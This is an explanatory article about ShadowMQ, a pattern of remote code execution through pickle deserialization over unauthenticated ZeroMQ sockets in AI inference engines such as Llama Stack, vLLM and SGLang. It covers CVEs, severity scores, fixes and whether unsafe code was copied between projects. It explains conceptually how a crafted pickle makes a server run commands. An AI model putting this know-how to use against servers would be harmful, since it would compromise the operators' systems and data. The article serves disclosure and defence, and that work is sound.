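# ShadowMQ: the Llama Stack flaw and the same unsafe code in other AI inference engines

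## Why can receiving a message let an attacker run code on an AI server?

In September 2024, researchers at the security company Oligo told Meta about a flaw in Llama Stack, Meta's open-source framework for building applications on its Llama models. Llama Stack read messages from a network socket in a way that let the sender run code on the server. Meta replaced the unsafe code in October, and *CVE-2024-50050* (Lumelsky, 2025) described the flaw publicly for Oligo the following January. By November 2025, Oligo had found the same pattern in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, and had named it ShadowMQ.

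All of these programs are inference engines or contain one. An inference engine loads a trained model's weights once, then can use that copy to answer requests from many users. vLLM is the natural example, since *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (2025) calls it the de facto industry standard.

### One model, many processes

Large models do not fit on a single graphics processor (GPU). vLLM's *Architecture Overview* gives the example of a model with 405 billion parameters, which has roughly 810 gigabytes of weights, while an NVIDIA H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory. Sixteen of these GPUs can share the weights at about 50 gigabytes each. With eight GPUs per machine, as in an example from vLLM's scaling guide, the model needs two machines. The engine splits each layer across the GPUs of one machine (tensor parallelism) and gives each machine a different set of consecutive layers (pipeline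 parallelism).

vLLM runs one operating-system process per GPU, called a worker. Another process, the engine core, decides which requests to advance at each step and hands out the work. A third kind, the API server, takes requests from users over HTTP and streams the answers back. One machine with four GPUs therefore runs six processes. An eight-GPU deployment that runs four copies of a model side by side needs 17.

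These processes exchange messages constantly. A language model produces its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the workers need instructions at each step, so any delay in the messages slows responses for every user. In vLLM's older design, V0, the scheduler and one of the workers shared a process just to reduce this overhead. The newer V1 separates them but sends the workers only what has changed since the last step, according to vLLM's announcement of V1.

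The public API is a poor fit for this traffic because it is designed for text requests from outsiders, while the workers need compact messages that carry the program's own data structures. So engines open further connections for internal use, usually assuming that only their own parts will use them. vLLM's *Security* page describes traffic between machines as "insecure by default" and tells operators to put the machines on an isolated network. PyTorch's distributed features, which vLLM uses for some of this traffic, have no authorization step, for performance reasons, and accept connections from anywhere. Setting an API key does not protect these connections, because the key covers only part of the HTTP interface and none of the internal ports.

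### ZeroMQ sockets

The engines in Oligo's report used ZeroMQ, a library for passing data between processes, for their internal messages. Python programs use it through a package called pyzmq. To link two processes, one binds a socket to an address, made up of a network interface and a port number, and waits there. The other connects to that address. ZeroMQ's guide compares the binding side to a server and the connecting side to a client, but messages can travel either way, so the connecting side may well be the one that receives them.

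A computer usually has several network interfaces. The loopback interface carries traffic only between processes on the same machine, while others may connect to a private network of servers or to the internet. According to ZeroMQ's *zmq_tcp* manual page, a program that binds a socket can name one interface or use an asterisk to mean all of them. Binding to all interfaces exposes the socket to every network the machine is on, which can mean the whole internet for a rented cloud server with no firewall, whereas an attacker needs access to the machine itself to reach a loopback socket. The asterisk is also easier, since the programmer doesn't need to know the machine's addresses, and the first example in ZeroMQ's guide uses it.

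ZeroMQ does not check who is at the other end of a connection unless the programmer turns that on. Its default mechanism, NULL, provides "no security or confidentiality", according to ZeroMQ's manual page *zmq_null*. Another mechanism, CURVE, encrypts and authenticates connections. PyZMQ's *Enabling CURVE security* describes the setup: the programmer generates a key pair for one side, gives the public key to every client and sets options on each socket. A client without that key cannot connect. If the programmer skips these steps, the socket still works, but strangers can use it as well as the engine's workers.

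### How reading a pickle runs code

ZeroMQ carries bytes, but Python programs work with objects such as lists, dictionaries and class instances. The sender therefore has to turn an object into bytes (serialization), and the receiver has to turn the bytes back into an object (deserialization). Pickle, Python's built-in format for this, is dangerous because it can represent almost any object.

Pickle converts an object into a sequence of instructions for rebuilding it, much like a small program. *PICKLEFUZZER* (Applegate and Kellas, 2026) calls this sequence a pickle program. On the receiving side, a part of Python called the Pickle Virtual Machine carries out the instructions from first to last, with no branches. It works on a stack, a pile of values that instructions add items to and remove items from. If the message is a dictionary that holds a request number and a list of tokens, the instructions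 amount to putting the request number on the stack, adding the tokens, gathering the tokens into a list, gathering everything into a dictionary, and stopping. The receiving program gets back whatever is on top of the stack at the end.

None of that is harmful. But programs also send objects of classes that their programmers defined, and the machine needs the class to rebuild such an object. According to the documentation for Python's *pickle*, the format stores a class or function only by its name and its module's name, without its code. Pickle therefore has an instruction that imports a class or function by name and puts it on the stack, and another that calls it with arguments from the stack. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a legitimate use of these instructions, in which a machine-learning library can save an array of weights as a call to the function that reads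 those weights back from a file.

By default, the machine imports any name it finds. An attacker who writes the bytes by hand can therefore name a function unrelated to rebuilding objects and choose its arguments. Python's standard library includes functions that run operating-system commands, so the attacker does not have to send any code or find a second bug in the server. The machine's lack of branches doesn't prevent this, because the attack needs only one call.

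Lumelsky describes one detail differently, saying that Python looks for a special method on the incoming object during deserialization and runs what the method specifies. According to Kellas and colleagues, that method runs on the sender's side during serialization, and Python writes the function name and arguments it returns into the bytes. Python's documentation supports their version. The server therefore never needs to have the attacker's class, so removing suspicious classes from the server wouldn't stop the attack.

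JSON, the text format common on the web, has no instructions of this kind. By default, a JSON parser returns only text, numbers, true or false, an empty value, lists and dictionaries. A program may still use the data unsafely afterwards, but reading it does not in itself run anything. *CWE-502*, a coding guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), shows a program in which hostile bytes run commands when pickle reads them but cause only a parsing error in the JSON version. JSON is less convenient than pickle because somebody has to write the code that turns each kind of object into plain data and back.

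### Two lines in pyzmq

pyzmq has a convenience method, `recv_pyobj`, that receives a message and unpickles it at once. Its whole body is two lines:

```python
msg = self.recv(flags)
return self._deserialize(msg, pickle.loads)
```

The first line reads the bytes of the next message from the socket. The second passes them to `pickle.loads`, Python's function for reading a pickle, and returns the resulting object. `pickle.loads` carries out every instruction in the message, including the hostile call, before it returns the object. Checking afterwards that the object is a dictionary with the expected fields and a plausible request number therefore can't prevent the attack, and the object may look normal anyway.

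A useful check has to run between the two lines, while the message is still raw bytes, and `recv_pyobj` provides no way to add one there. Judging the bytes by their content is also difficult. Security companies offer scanners that look for dangerous function names in pickle files, but Applegate and Kellas found 14 discrepancies between the three pickle implementations that ship with Python, and four of these could let a malicious file past a scanner. Checking where the bytes came from is more reliable, for instance with an HMAC, a tag that only the holder of a secret key can compute.

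PyZMQ's documentation now warns that calling `recv_pyobj` is "explicitly trusting incoming messages with full arbitrary code execution", and that deserializing a pickle already counts as acting on it. It describes the built-in serialization methods as meant for convenience and demonstration. Since version 26.2.1, the maintainers have discouraged using `recv_pyobj` without message authentication, though the change log states that the method is not deprecated.

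### What an attack needs

The attack works only if three conditions all hold, so a project can fix the flaw by removing any one of them. The attacker must be able to reach one of the engine's sockets or impersonate the machine at the other end of the connection. The engine must accept the message without authenticating the sender. The receiving process must then unpickle the message.

How hard the socket is to attack depends on which side unpickles the messages. If the process that binds the socket also unpickles, an attacker with network access only has to connect and send a message. When vLLM's V0 engine ran across several machines, the secondary machines connected to a socket on the primary and unpickled whatever arrived, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities. To attack the secondaries, an attacker first has to take over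 the primary, or redirect traffic on the local network so that the secondaries receive messages from an impostor. An attacker who takes over the primary can then use the flaw to break into every other machine in the group. Authentication would do little to prevent this, since the primary would hold the authentication keys.

To run code this way, an attacker must control the bytes of the internal message itself. An ordinary user's prompt cannot do this because it reaches the API server as text. If the server later pickles the prompt for the workers, the resulting instruction only puts that text on the stack, whatever the text contains.

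An attacker who manages that can run commands with the permissions of the inference process. Oligo says the attacker could then steal model data and secrets, move into other internal systems, or mine cryptocurrency on the GPUs.

### CVE numbers and CVSS scores

Security teams track flaws by CVE number, a public identifier for one known vulnerability, made up of a year and a serial number. The GCVE (2024) database's copy of the record for CVE-2024-50050 lists the product, the affected versions, the type of weakness ("Deserialization of Untrusted Data"), and Meta as the organisation that assigned the number. That number covers only Llama Stack. When the same mistake turned up in other engines, some received their own numbers and others received none. Tools that compare a company's software against the list of CVEs miss flaws without numbers, which Oligo calls shadow vulnerabilities.

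A flaw usually also has a CVSS score, a severity rating from 0 to 10. A formula computes it from stated assumptions: where the attacker must be, how difficult the attack is, what privileges it requires, whether a user has to do something, and how much damage follows. The assumption about the attacker's position is called the attack vector. *Network* means that the attack works across routers, possibly from anywhere on the internet. *Adjacent* means that the attacker must be on the same local network or inside the same restricted zone. *Local* means that the attacker must already have some access to the machine, or must trick a user into opening or running something there. (There is also a *physical* vector, for attacks that involve touching the hardware.)

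The vector changes the score less than one might guess. For a flaw that is easy to exploit, requires no login or user action, and gives the attacker full control of the affected program, version 3.1 of the formula yields 9.8 if the vector is network, 8.8 if it is adjacent and 8.4 if it is local. An operator who reads only the score could easily miss whether an attacker can reach the server from the internet or only from the local network.

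OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2016* (2026) describes a vLLM flaw in which the primary machine binds a ZeroMQ socket to all interfaces, so any client that can reach the machine over the network can connect. Its attack vector is network, but it scores 7.5 because the assessors counted only a loss of availability. Another vLLM entry covers the unpickling flaw on the secondary machines, which lets an attacker run code. That flaw scores 8.0, with an adjacent attack vector and the assumption that the attacker already has some low-level privileges. With a network vector and everything else unchanged, the formula would give 8.8.

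Assessors can also disagree about how severe a flaw is. Meta scored CVE-2024-50050 at 6.3, which is medium. The security company Snyk scored it 9.8 under CVSS version 3.1 and 9.3 under version 4.0, both critical.

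## What was wrong in Meta's Llama Stack, and how was it fixed?

Meta introduced Llama Stack in July 2024 to give developers a single set of interfaces for the parts of an AI application, such as inference, safety checks, memory and evaluation. A component called a provider does the work behind each interface, and developers can choose which provider to use. For inference, the options include cloud services such as AWS Bedrock and Together AI, engines such as vLLM, and Meta's own code, called Meta Reference. Meta Reference was the default, and according to Lumelsky only its inference code had the flaw.

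The name "meta-reference" is a little confusing because Meta also uses it for providers that do other jobs. A sample configuration from vLLM uses vLLM for inference and meta-reference for agents and evaluation. A server set up that way never runs the vulnerable Llama Stack code, although vLLM had a similar flaw.

Anyone who used Meta Reference for inference ran the vulnerable code, even with a small model on one GPU, because Llama Stack always started the model in a separate process and communicated with it through a ZeroMQ socket. According to a comment in Llama Stack's code from before the fix, the separate process let developers run a model in a notebook, for instance, without torchrun, the command-line tool normally used to start PyTorch's parallel workers. A later change, Llama Stack's *Add an option to not use elastic agents for meta-reference inference*, made the separate process optional.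 The lines it replaced show that Meta Reference handled one request at a time and answered any others with an error, so it would have been an odd choice for a busy public service.

### A request before the fix

Suppose a user asks for the longest river in France, with a temperature of 0.6 (which controls how random the answer may be) and a maximum length of 64 tokens. The main process puts the message, these two settings and a few others into a Python object called `InferenceArgs`. Meta's patch to Llama Stack, *JSON serialization for parallel processing queue*, shows the old code next to the new, so we can follow this object through both versions.

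In the old version, the main process pickled the object and sent it with `send_pyobj`, the counterpart of `recv_pyobj`. The leading worker read the bytes from its socket and passed them to `pickle.loads`. It then broadcast the resulting object to any workers on other GPUs, and all the workers began generating the answer.

For each token, the leading worker built a small object holding the token's number, its text and, if the user asked for them, the model's log probabilities. It pickled this object and sent it to the main process, which read it with `recv_pyobj`. Between tokens, the worker checked whether the main process had cancelled the request by unpickling any message that had arrived. If something went wrong during generation, the worker pickled the Python exception, and the main process unpickled it and raised it again.

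Both processes therefore unpickled what they received. Lumelsky describes this only in the main process, where a method called `run_inference` used pyzmq's `recv_pyobj`. The worker instead received the raw bytes and called `pickle.loads` on them directly, so a developer who searched the code for `recv_pyobj` would have missed this call. Neither process checked who had sent a message. The worker received an identifier with each message but used it only to address its replies.

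### The same request as JSON

Meta replaced pickle in both directions. The main process now turns the request for the longest river into text, roughly like this:

```json
{"payload": {"type": "task_request",
             "task": {"messages": [...],
                      "temperature": 0.6,
                      "max_gen_len": 64, ...}}}
```

The worker parses the text as JSON and passes the result to Pydantic, a Python library that checks data against declared types. The patch declares seven types of message: a question and an answer for checking that the model has loaded, a task, a result, an error, a cancellation and an end marker. Pydantic uses the `type` field to choose the declaration, then checks that the other fields fit it. For example, the temperature must be a number and the maximum length must be a whole number. If everything fits, the worker gets an `InferenceArgs` object much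 like the one it used to get from pickle.

Unlike with pickle, the receiver's code now determines what a message can turn into. The sender can only pick one of the seven declared types and fill in its fields. The worker ignores any message that doesn't match one of them.

The tokens come back the same way, as `task_response` messages. JSON cannot carry a Python exception, so the worker now sends only the text of the error, and the main process builds a new exception from it. Callers that didn't specify whether they wanted log probabilities used to send an empty value. Pydantic would now reject that value, so the patch converts it to false in the calling code.

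Meta did not add authentication. Someone who could write to the worker's socket could presumably still submit a task or cancel another user's request, but could no longer use a pickle to run commands. The patch also introduced an ordinary bug. After cancelling a request, the main process should call the socket's `recv` method to wait for the end marker, but the new code calls `send` with nothing to send. That would raise an error, which suggests that nobody tested cancellation before the release.

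### The broadcast between workers still uses pickle

The leading worker still passes each task to the other workers with a PyTorch function called `broadcast_object_list`, as it did before the patch. An error report in Llama Stack's *Commit graph* shows that this function relies on pickle. In March 2025, five months after the fix, a developer posted the chain of function calls that had led to a crash in Meta Reference. The chain runs from the worker's request loop into `broadcast_object_list` and ends in PyTorch code that ran out of data while unpickling the received bytes.

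This is much less dangerous than the original flaw. An attacker who writes to the ZeroMQ socket can't insert instructions into the broadcast, because the leading worker converts the message into a checked object and then makes the pickle itself. The attacker would have to get into PyTorch's connections between the workers. Those have no authentication either, but a copy of the project's README on the package-security site Socket lists Meta Reference under "Single Node", so this traffic should have no reason to leave the machine. With only one GPU, there are no other workers to receive the broadcast.

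### Could an outsider reach the socket?

Lumelsky is inconsistent about how exposed the ZeroMQ socket was. Lumelsky writes in the opening summary that attackers could execute code "from the network", and later describes a socket "that anyone could write to". The technical explanation is more careful and limits the attack to "scenarios where the ZeroMQ socket is exposed over the network".

How common those scenarios were depends mostly on the socket's default address, which Lumelsky doesn't give. Meta's patch doesn't show it either. The worker receives the address from the code that starts it, and none of the changed lines sets it. So if the socket listened on all interfaces before the fix, it still did afterwards.

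Oligo's demonstration doesn't settle the question either, because the attacking program looks for the socket on the machine where it is running, which would work even if the socket accepted only local connections. Lumelsky mentions scanning other machines as an alternative but doesn't report finding an exposed Llama Stack server that way.

The risk depends heavily on which network interface the socket used. If it used the loopback interface, only an attacker who could already run programs on the server could have used the flaw to take over the inference process and gain access to any model files and credentials that process could read. Loopback would have been enough for Meta Reference, since the main process and the workers ran on one machine.

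### From the report to the CVE

Oligo reported the flaw on 29 September 2024. Meta made an initial evaluation the next day, and on 1 October it confirmed that the relevant teams were working on a fix. Llama Stack's commit history shows that a developer, Dalton Flanagan, added the patch on 9 October. The day before, Flanagan had added a SECURITY.md file, where projects usually explain how to report vulnerabilities. Meta released the patch in version 0.0.41 on 10 October, 11 days after the report.

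That is fast, but users had little reason to install the fix quickly. The patch description covers JSON, a wrapper and two rounds of feedback, but not security. Meta published the CVE record on 23 October (Lumelsky gives the 24th), 13 days after the release. Oligo waited until January 2025 to publish its own account, by which time users had had about three months to upgrade.

The CVE record is also awkward to use because it identifies the vulnerable versions by the patch's 40-character commit identifier. Someone who installed Llama Stack as a Python package can't simply compare release numbers. The entry from the security company Snyk, *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting llama-stack package, versions [,0.0.41)* (2024), is clearer and recommends upgrading to version 0.0.41 or higher.

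### Why the scores range from 6.3 to 9.8

Lumelsky attributes the 6.3 score to Meta, but GCVE's copy of the record shows that it came from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, which added it on 24 October 2024. Meta's part of the record contains no score, so the dispute is between CISA and Snyk.

CISA assumed that an attacker could exploit the flaw easily over a network, but would need a low level of privileges on the system and could do only limited damage to its confidentiality, integrity and availability. Snyk's 9.8 is the result that CVSS 3.1 gives for an equally easy network attack that needs no privileges and does severe damage on all three counts. The same assumptions give 9.3 under CVSS 4.0, so Snyk's two figures reflect different formulas rather than different opinions of the flaw. Changing CISA's assumptions one at a time shows how much each contributes:

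| Privileges the attacker needs | Damage | CVSS 3.1 score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Limited | 6.3 (CISA) |
| None | Limited | 7.3 |
| Low | Severe | 8.8 |
| None | Severe | 9.8 (Snyk) |

Most of the gap comes from how each rated the damage, and CISA's assumption about that is hard to defend. An attacker who can run commands as the inference process can read the data it handles, change its answers or shut it down. CISA seems to have thought so too, since it rated the technical impact as "total" in a separate assessment on the same record. Snyk's assumption about privileges is also easier to defend if the socket was open to the network, because the code didn't require a password or key from the sender.

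But both scores assume that the socket was open to the network. If it accepted only local connections, strangers on the internet could not exploit the flaw directly. An attacker with an ordinary account on the machine could still do severe damage, so the formula would give 7.8, which is a serious score.

The US National Vulnerability Database, which often adds its own score, has put its analysis of this flaw on hold. CISA recorded no known exploitation when it assessed the flaw in October 2024. On 31 October 2026, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a statistical model, estimated a 0.9% chance that attackers would use the flaw in the next 30 days.

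### The pyzmq maintainer's reply

The maintainer of pyzmq agreed with Oligo that this use of `recv_pyobj` was unsafe, but placed the responsibility with Meta, writing that it "sounds like meta-llama made an unsafe choice". Like pickle, the method is only for trusted sources, and pyzmq doesn't itself expose it on an open socket. The maintainer relied on Oligo's description of an open socket, so the reply isn't independent evidence that the socket was exposed.

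The maintainer has a point, since Llama Stack's developers chose the socket's address, left out authentication and decided to use pickle. But pyzmq's serialization guide used to describe the built-in methods as designed for convenience rather than performance, with no mention of safety. It also included an example that decompressed and unpickled data from a socket without checking the sender. A developer who copied that example onto an exposed socket would have created the same flaw.

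On 22 October 2024, the day before Meta published the CVE record, the maintainers merged PyZMQ's *[DOC] warn about and de-emphasize send/recv_pyobj* (2024). It added the warnings about code execution and told developers never to use `recv_pyobj` on a socket that might receive untrusted messages without first authenticating the sender. For protection it suggested CURVE, file permissions on sockets that stay within one machine, or an HMAC. It also switched one sample program from pickle to JSON. It changed no other code, so `recv_pyobj` works as it did before, although Lumelsky calls the change a fix on pyzmq's part.

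Lumelsky praised the new documentation in January 2025. When Oligo described the wider ShadowMQ pattern that November, it said documentation rarely warns about `recv_pyobj`, overlooking the warning pyzmq had added a year earlier.

The maintainers also replaced the unsafe example with a signed one. The sender compresses the pickle, computes an HMAC from it with a shared secret key, and sends both. The receiver computes the HMAC again and compares the two before it decompresses or unpickles anything, which is the right order. Unfortunately, the code doesn't run as printed. In the documentation for version 27.2.0, PyZMQ still has three errors that were there from the start:

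- The first line misspells the name of Python's `hashlib` module, so the program stops immediately.
- The signing function has a leftover `self` parameter, so the other functions call it with too few arguments.
- The sending function tries to sign a variable called `zobj`, which doesn't exist. The compressed pickle is in `z`.

All three errors crash the program, so none would make it accept an unsigned message. But a developer in a hurry has to debug the safe version before using it, while `recv_pyobj` works immediately.

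## Which other engines had the flaw, and was it copied from one to another?

After finding the flaw in Llama Stack, Oligo Security looked for the same combination of ZeroMQ and pickle in other inference engines. It published the results on 13 November 2025. Five more projects unpickled messages from unauthenticated ZeroMQ sockets, and Oligo recorded demonstrations of attacks on two of them, TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Oligo attributed the similarity to code reuse, reporting that developers had adapted entire files from one another's projects with few changes and had copied some of the code "line-for-line".

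Oligo applies this explanation to the whole group, but it says where the unsafe code came from for only two of the six projects:

| Project | CVE in Oligo's report | Source of the unsafe code, according to Oligo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Not given |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Not given |
| TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Not given |
| SGLang | None | vLLM |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | vLLM and SGLang |
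| Sarathi-Serve | None | Not given |

Oligo's post names six projects and four CVEs, so the "over 30" vulnerabilities that some summaries attribute to ShadowMQ are a mistake. The post's only large number, "thousands", refers to ZeroMQ sockets on the public internet.

### vLLM's broadcast queue

vLLM matters most for the copying claim because Oligo names it as a source for both SGLang and Modular. Its unsafe code is in a class called `MessageQueue`, which one worker uses to send the same Python object to all the others. If sixteen GPUs on two machines share every layer of a model, for example, one worker writes to the queue and fifteen read from it.

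According to vLLM's source code, the writer pickles each object once. The seven readers on its own machine pick up the pickle from shared memory, which has room for ten messages of up to about 10 megabytes each. If a message is too large, the writer sends it to them through a local ZeroMQ socket instead. The eight readers on the other machine have no access to that memory, so they receive every message through a ZeroMQ socket over the network. They read it like this:

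```python
recv = socket.recv(copy=False)
return pickle.loads(recv.buffer)
```

These lines do the same thing as pyzmq's `recv_pyobj` without calling it.

All fifteen readers unpickle the data they receive, but only the eight on the second machine receive it over the network. The writer receives only short notices that readers have subscribed, and it leaves these as raw bytes instead of unpickling them, so a stranger who connects to the writer can't attack it with a pickle.

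An attacker must first take over or impersonate the primary machine, which is why NVD's *CVE-2025-30165 Detail* calls the flaw an "escalation point". It affects the V0 engine only when tensor parallelism spans multiple machines, which the maintainers don't expect to be common. Operators can avoid it by splitting each layer within one machine and using pipeline parallelism between machines, as in the earlier example of a 405-billion-parameter model.

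### SGLang's adapted file

The best evidence of copying comes from SGLang, an engine that its developers say runs on more than 400,000 GPUs. Oligo reports that the vulnerable file begins with "Adapted from vLLM" and contains the same deserialization logic as CVE-2025-30165. Since that CVE concerns the broadcast queue, the file is presumably SGLang's version of `MessageQueue`.

A header like this doesn't prove by itself that the unsafe lines came from vLLM, because somebody could since have rewritten the code below it. But Oligo also found that the logic matched, and SGLang's developers had no reason to credit vLLM for code they had written themselves. SGLang's README lists vLLM among six projects whose designs its developers learned from and whose code they reused.

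The dates suggest that SGLang's developers added the file to an existing engine. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates SGLang's repository to 8 January 2024, five months before vLLM merged the first version of its broadcast code. So the header accounts for one file, but not necessarily for the use of pickle in the rest of SGLang.

SGLang's developers could also have learned to use ZeroMQ from LightLLM, another engine their README credits. LightLLM's documentation says its processes work together "through zmq and rpc". (RPC, or remote procedure call, lets one process call a function in another.) The description of that design doesn't mention pickle, so it doesn't show that the unsafe part came from LightLLM.

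### Modular's cache agent

In Modular's Max Server, the flaw was in an agent for the KV cache, where an engine stores intermediate results to avoid reprocessing earlier tokens. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-60455* (2025), the flaw affected only servers whose operators had turned on this agent with an option marked "experimental".

According to SentinelOne, a security company, Modular removed the pickle code in three commits, from the agent, from the code that decoded its events, and from a client and a service that had used pickle by default.

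Oligo says that Modular "borrowed logic from both vLLM and SGLang", which is a weaker claim than saying it copied a file. Oligo doesn't identify the borrowed lines or quote a header. Modular's developers would have had to adapt anything they took from `MessageQueue`, because a cache agent does a different job from a queue that broadcasts instructions to workers.

The claim is still plausible. Oligo's researchers examined the code closely enough to attack it, and developers often borrow an approach without keeping the original file intact. GitLab's entry links to the line-by-line history of the agent's file, which is the natural place to look for a credit or a matching passage. So far, the only evidence for this link is a single sentence from Oligo.

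### TensorRT-LLM and Sarathi-Serve

The Python executor in NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM uses several processes to run a model. NVIDIA's *Source code for tensorrt_llm.executor.utils* includes one setting for starting a proxy as a separate process and another for the address of the connection between processes. The class that carries the messages is called `ZeroMqQueue`, according to the automated code reviewer CodeRabbit's summary of a later code change.

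GCVE's *CVE-2025-23254* (2025) reproduces NVIDIA's description of the flaw, in which NVIDIA places it in the Python executor and assumes the attacker has local access to the server. The description has no information about where the code came from.

Oligo doesn't identify a source for TensorRT-LLM's unsafe code either. It groups TensorRT-LLM with vLLM, SGLang and Modular as having "nearly identical unsafe patterns", by which it means that they all unpickled data from unauthenticated ZeroMQ sockets. Two teams could easily do that without sharing code. NVIDIA's developers may have copied something, but Oligo's only evidence is the resemblance.

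Sarathi-Serve is a research prototype that Microsoft published alongside a 2024 conference paper on making inference faster. According to its README, the project "originally started as a fork of the vLLM project" and kept only the most critical features. A fork begins as a complete copy of another project's code, so Sarathi-Serve may have inherited the flaw from vLLM.

The dates make it unlikely that Sarathi-Serve copied the flaw from vLLM, at least through the broadcast queue. Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama* dates Sarathi-Serve's repository to 2 November 2023, more than seven months before vLLM merged the first version of the queue. Microsoft's researchers could have imported newer vLLM code later or written the unsafe code themselves. Oligo doesn't describe the code, and the flaw has no CVE record. So although Microsoft copied vLLM, we don't know whether it copied this flaw.

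### Was Meta's code the original?

Oligo's researchers first noticed the unsafe combination of ZeroMQ and pickle in Llama Stack, but they don't trace any other engine's code back to Meta. They used "root cause" to mean that combination. The Hacker News, reporting on their findings, described the vulnerability in Meta's framework as "the root cause", so a reader could easily conclude that the other engines had inherited the flaw from Llama Stack.

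The history of vLLM's queue is also evidence against Meta being the origin. The vLLM developer youkaichao (2024), in *[Core][Distributed] add shm broadcast* proposed a way for workers to pass Python objects through shared memory. On a machine with eight H100 GPUs, the change raised throughput by about 3.5%, from 32.76 to 33.91 requests per second. Reviewers asked about processor load and whether the queue could hang, and vLLM merged the code on 21 June 2024.

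Meta created Llama Stack's repository four days later, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Composable building blocks to build Llama Apps*. The first commit in Llama Stack's *llama-toolchain* (2024), as Meta then called the project, dates from 23 July. vLLM's developers could not have copied the original queue from Llama Stack, because Meta had not yet published that code.

That first version of the queue was only for workers on the same machine. Version 0.5.2 added ZeroMQ for "broadcasting large objects", according to vLLM's release notes, and vLLM's security advisory (2025) lists 0.5.2 as the first affected version. It came out in July, the same month as Llama Stack's first public code, so the dates are weaker evidence about whether the ZeroMQ part was copied.

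The designs are better evidence, and they suggest that vLLM's code wasn't copied from Llama Stack. In Llama Stack, the main process sent a request to one worker and used `recv_pyobj` to read the answer token by token. vLLM's queue sends each object to many workers, carries no answers back, and doesn't use `recv_pyobj`. There is no sign that Meta copied vLLM either.

### A convenient method and a common habit

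So the evidence for copying is strong for SGLang's adapted file, weak for Modular, and missing for the unsafe code in the other engines. Oligo also blames "a single function in a single library", pyzmq's `recv_pyobj`. PyZMQ's guide introduces it alongside an equally short method for JSON. The JSON method can't handle arbitrary objects, so developers had a reason to choose the unsafe one.

This explains the main process in Llama Stack well, but not vLLM's queue or Llama Stack's worker. Both received raw bytes and called `pickle.loads` directly, so they would have been vulnerable even if pyzmq had never offered `recv_pyobj`.

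Alternatively, developers may have kept choosing pickle independently because it was convenient. Orca Security describes it as the easiest choice for fast-moving projects that focus on performance.

SGLang is good evidence of this habit, because researchers kept finding the pattern in other parts of its code. In February 2026, Orca's Igor Stepansky found that a message broker for SGLang's image and video models unpickled whatever arrived on its socket. The developers had added the broker on 5 November 2025, eight days before Oligo published its report. Stepansky found the same mistake in code maintained by a different team, which receives data from separate encoder processes.

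In July, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) described another case, in a backup system for models spread across many GPUs. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities, noted that the flaw resembled earlier ones in SGLang.

These three parts of SGLang are unlikely to be further copies of vLLM's queue. In each of them, the process that unpickles messages binds the socket and waits for them to arrive, whereas in vLLM's queue that process connects to a socket elsewhere. SGLang's developers may have copied code between their own components, but neither Orca nor CERT/CC reports that they did.

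vLLM's developers repeated the mistake too. OSV's *vLLM Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Mooncake Integration* (2025) covers a separate flaw, also involving pickle, in the code that connects vLLM to another system called Mooncake. It affects only deployments that use this integration, so it is not the broadcast-queue flaw under another number.

Copying can be hard to tell apart from habit, because a developer who rewrites another engine's approach from memory leaves no header crediting the source. Oligo adds that code-generation tools such as ChatGPT tend to reproduce common examples whether or not they are safe, but it doesn't identify any code in these engines that such a tool wrote.

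The difference matters to anyone looking for more cases. Comparing files across projects would find SGLang's adapted queue but probably miss its newer broker, and searching for `recv_pyobj` would miss both. Searching for `pickle.loads` would find both, but someone would then have to trace where the bytes in each call come from, and Orca counted more than 20 such calls in SGLang alone.

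## What did each project change, and how much risk remained?

Each project dealt with the flaw separately. Meta moved Llama Stack to JSON in October 2024, and NVIDIA, vLLM and Modular responded between April and June 2025. When Oligo published its report in November 2025, it listed only two engines as still unsafe. It called SGLang's fixes incomplete, and Sarathi-Serve had none.

| Engine | CVE | Score and attack vector | Conditions for an attack | Remedy | Fixed version | Date |
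| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | 8.8, local | Local access with low privileges | HMAC check before unpickling | 0.18.2 | 29 April 2025 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | 8.0, adjacent | V0 engine with tensor parallelism across machines | V0 left unfixed, V1 on by default, network isolation | 0.10.0 (added later) | 6 May 2025 |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | 9.3 (CVSS 4.0), network | Experimental cache agent turned on | msgpack instead of pickle | 25.6 | June 2025 |
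| SGLang | None | None | Not published | Incomplete fixes | None | As of November 2025 |
| Sarathi-Serve | None | None | Not published | None | None | As of November 2025 |

The dates for TensorRT-LLM and vLLM are when their public notices appeared. Modular's date is the one Oligo Security gives for the patch, because the CVE record didn't appear until 18 November.

### Modular switched to a data-only format

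Modular replaced pickle with msgpack, a binary format similar to JSON but more compact. Like JSON, it carries only plain data, so a malicious message can't run a command even if it reaches the socket.

Msgpack doesn't verify who sent a message, though. Without separate authentication, anyone who could reach Modular's cache agent could presumably still send it false data in the right format.

Developers can also reintroduce pickle through msgpack, which lets a program define its own extra types. vLLM's V1 engine has two such types for pickled data. According to vLLM's *serial_utils*, the decoder unpickles this data only if the operator has turned on the `VLLM_ALLOW_INSECURE_SERIALIZATION` setting, and otherwise raises an error.

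Modular's flaw has two quite different severity scores. OSV's *GHSA-7xcv-9j6c-2fmc* (2025) gives 9.3 under CVSS 4.0, for a network attack that needs no privileges. *CVE-2025-60455* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives 8.4 under CVSS 3, which is the formula's result for an easy local attack that needs no privileges. Both scores apply to a server whose operator has turned on the experimental agent, and they don't reflect how few operators may have done so.

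### TensorRT-LLM checks the sender first

NVIDIA kept pickle and added an HMAC check. An HMAC combines a secret key *K* with a message *m* using a hash function *H*, which turns input of any length into a short, fixed-length output:

`HMAC(K, m) = H((K ⊕ a) ‖ H((K ⊕ b) ‖ m))`

Here *a* and *b* are public constants, ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, and ‖ joins them end to end.

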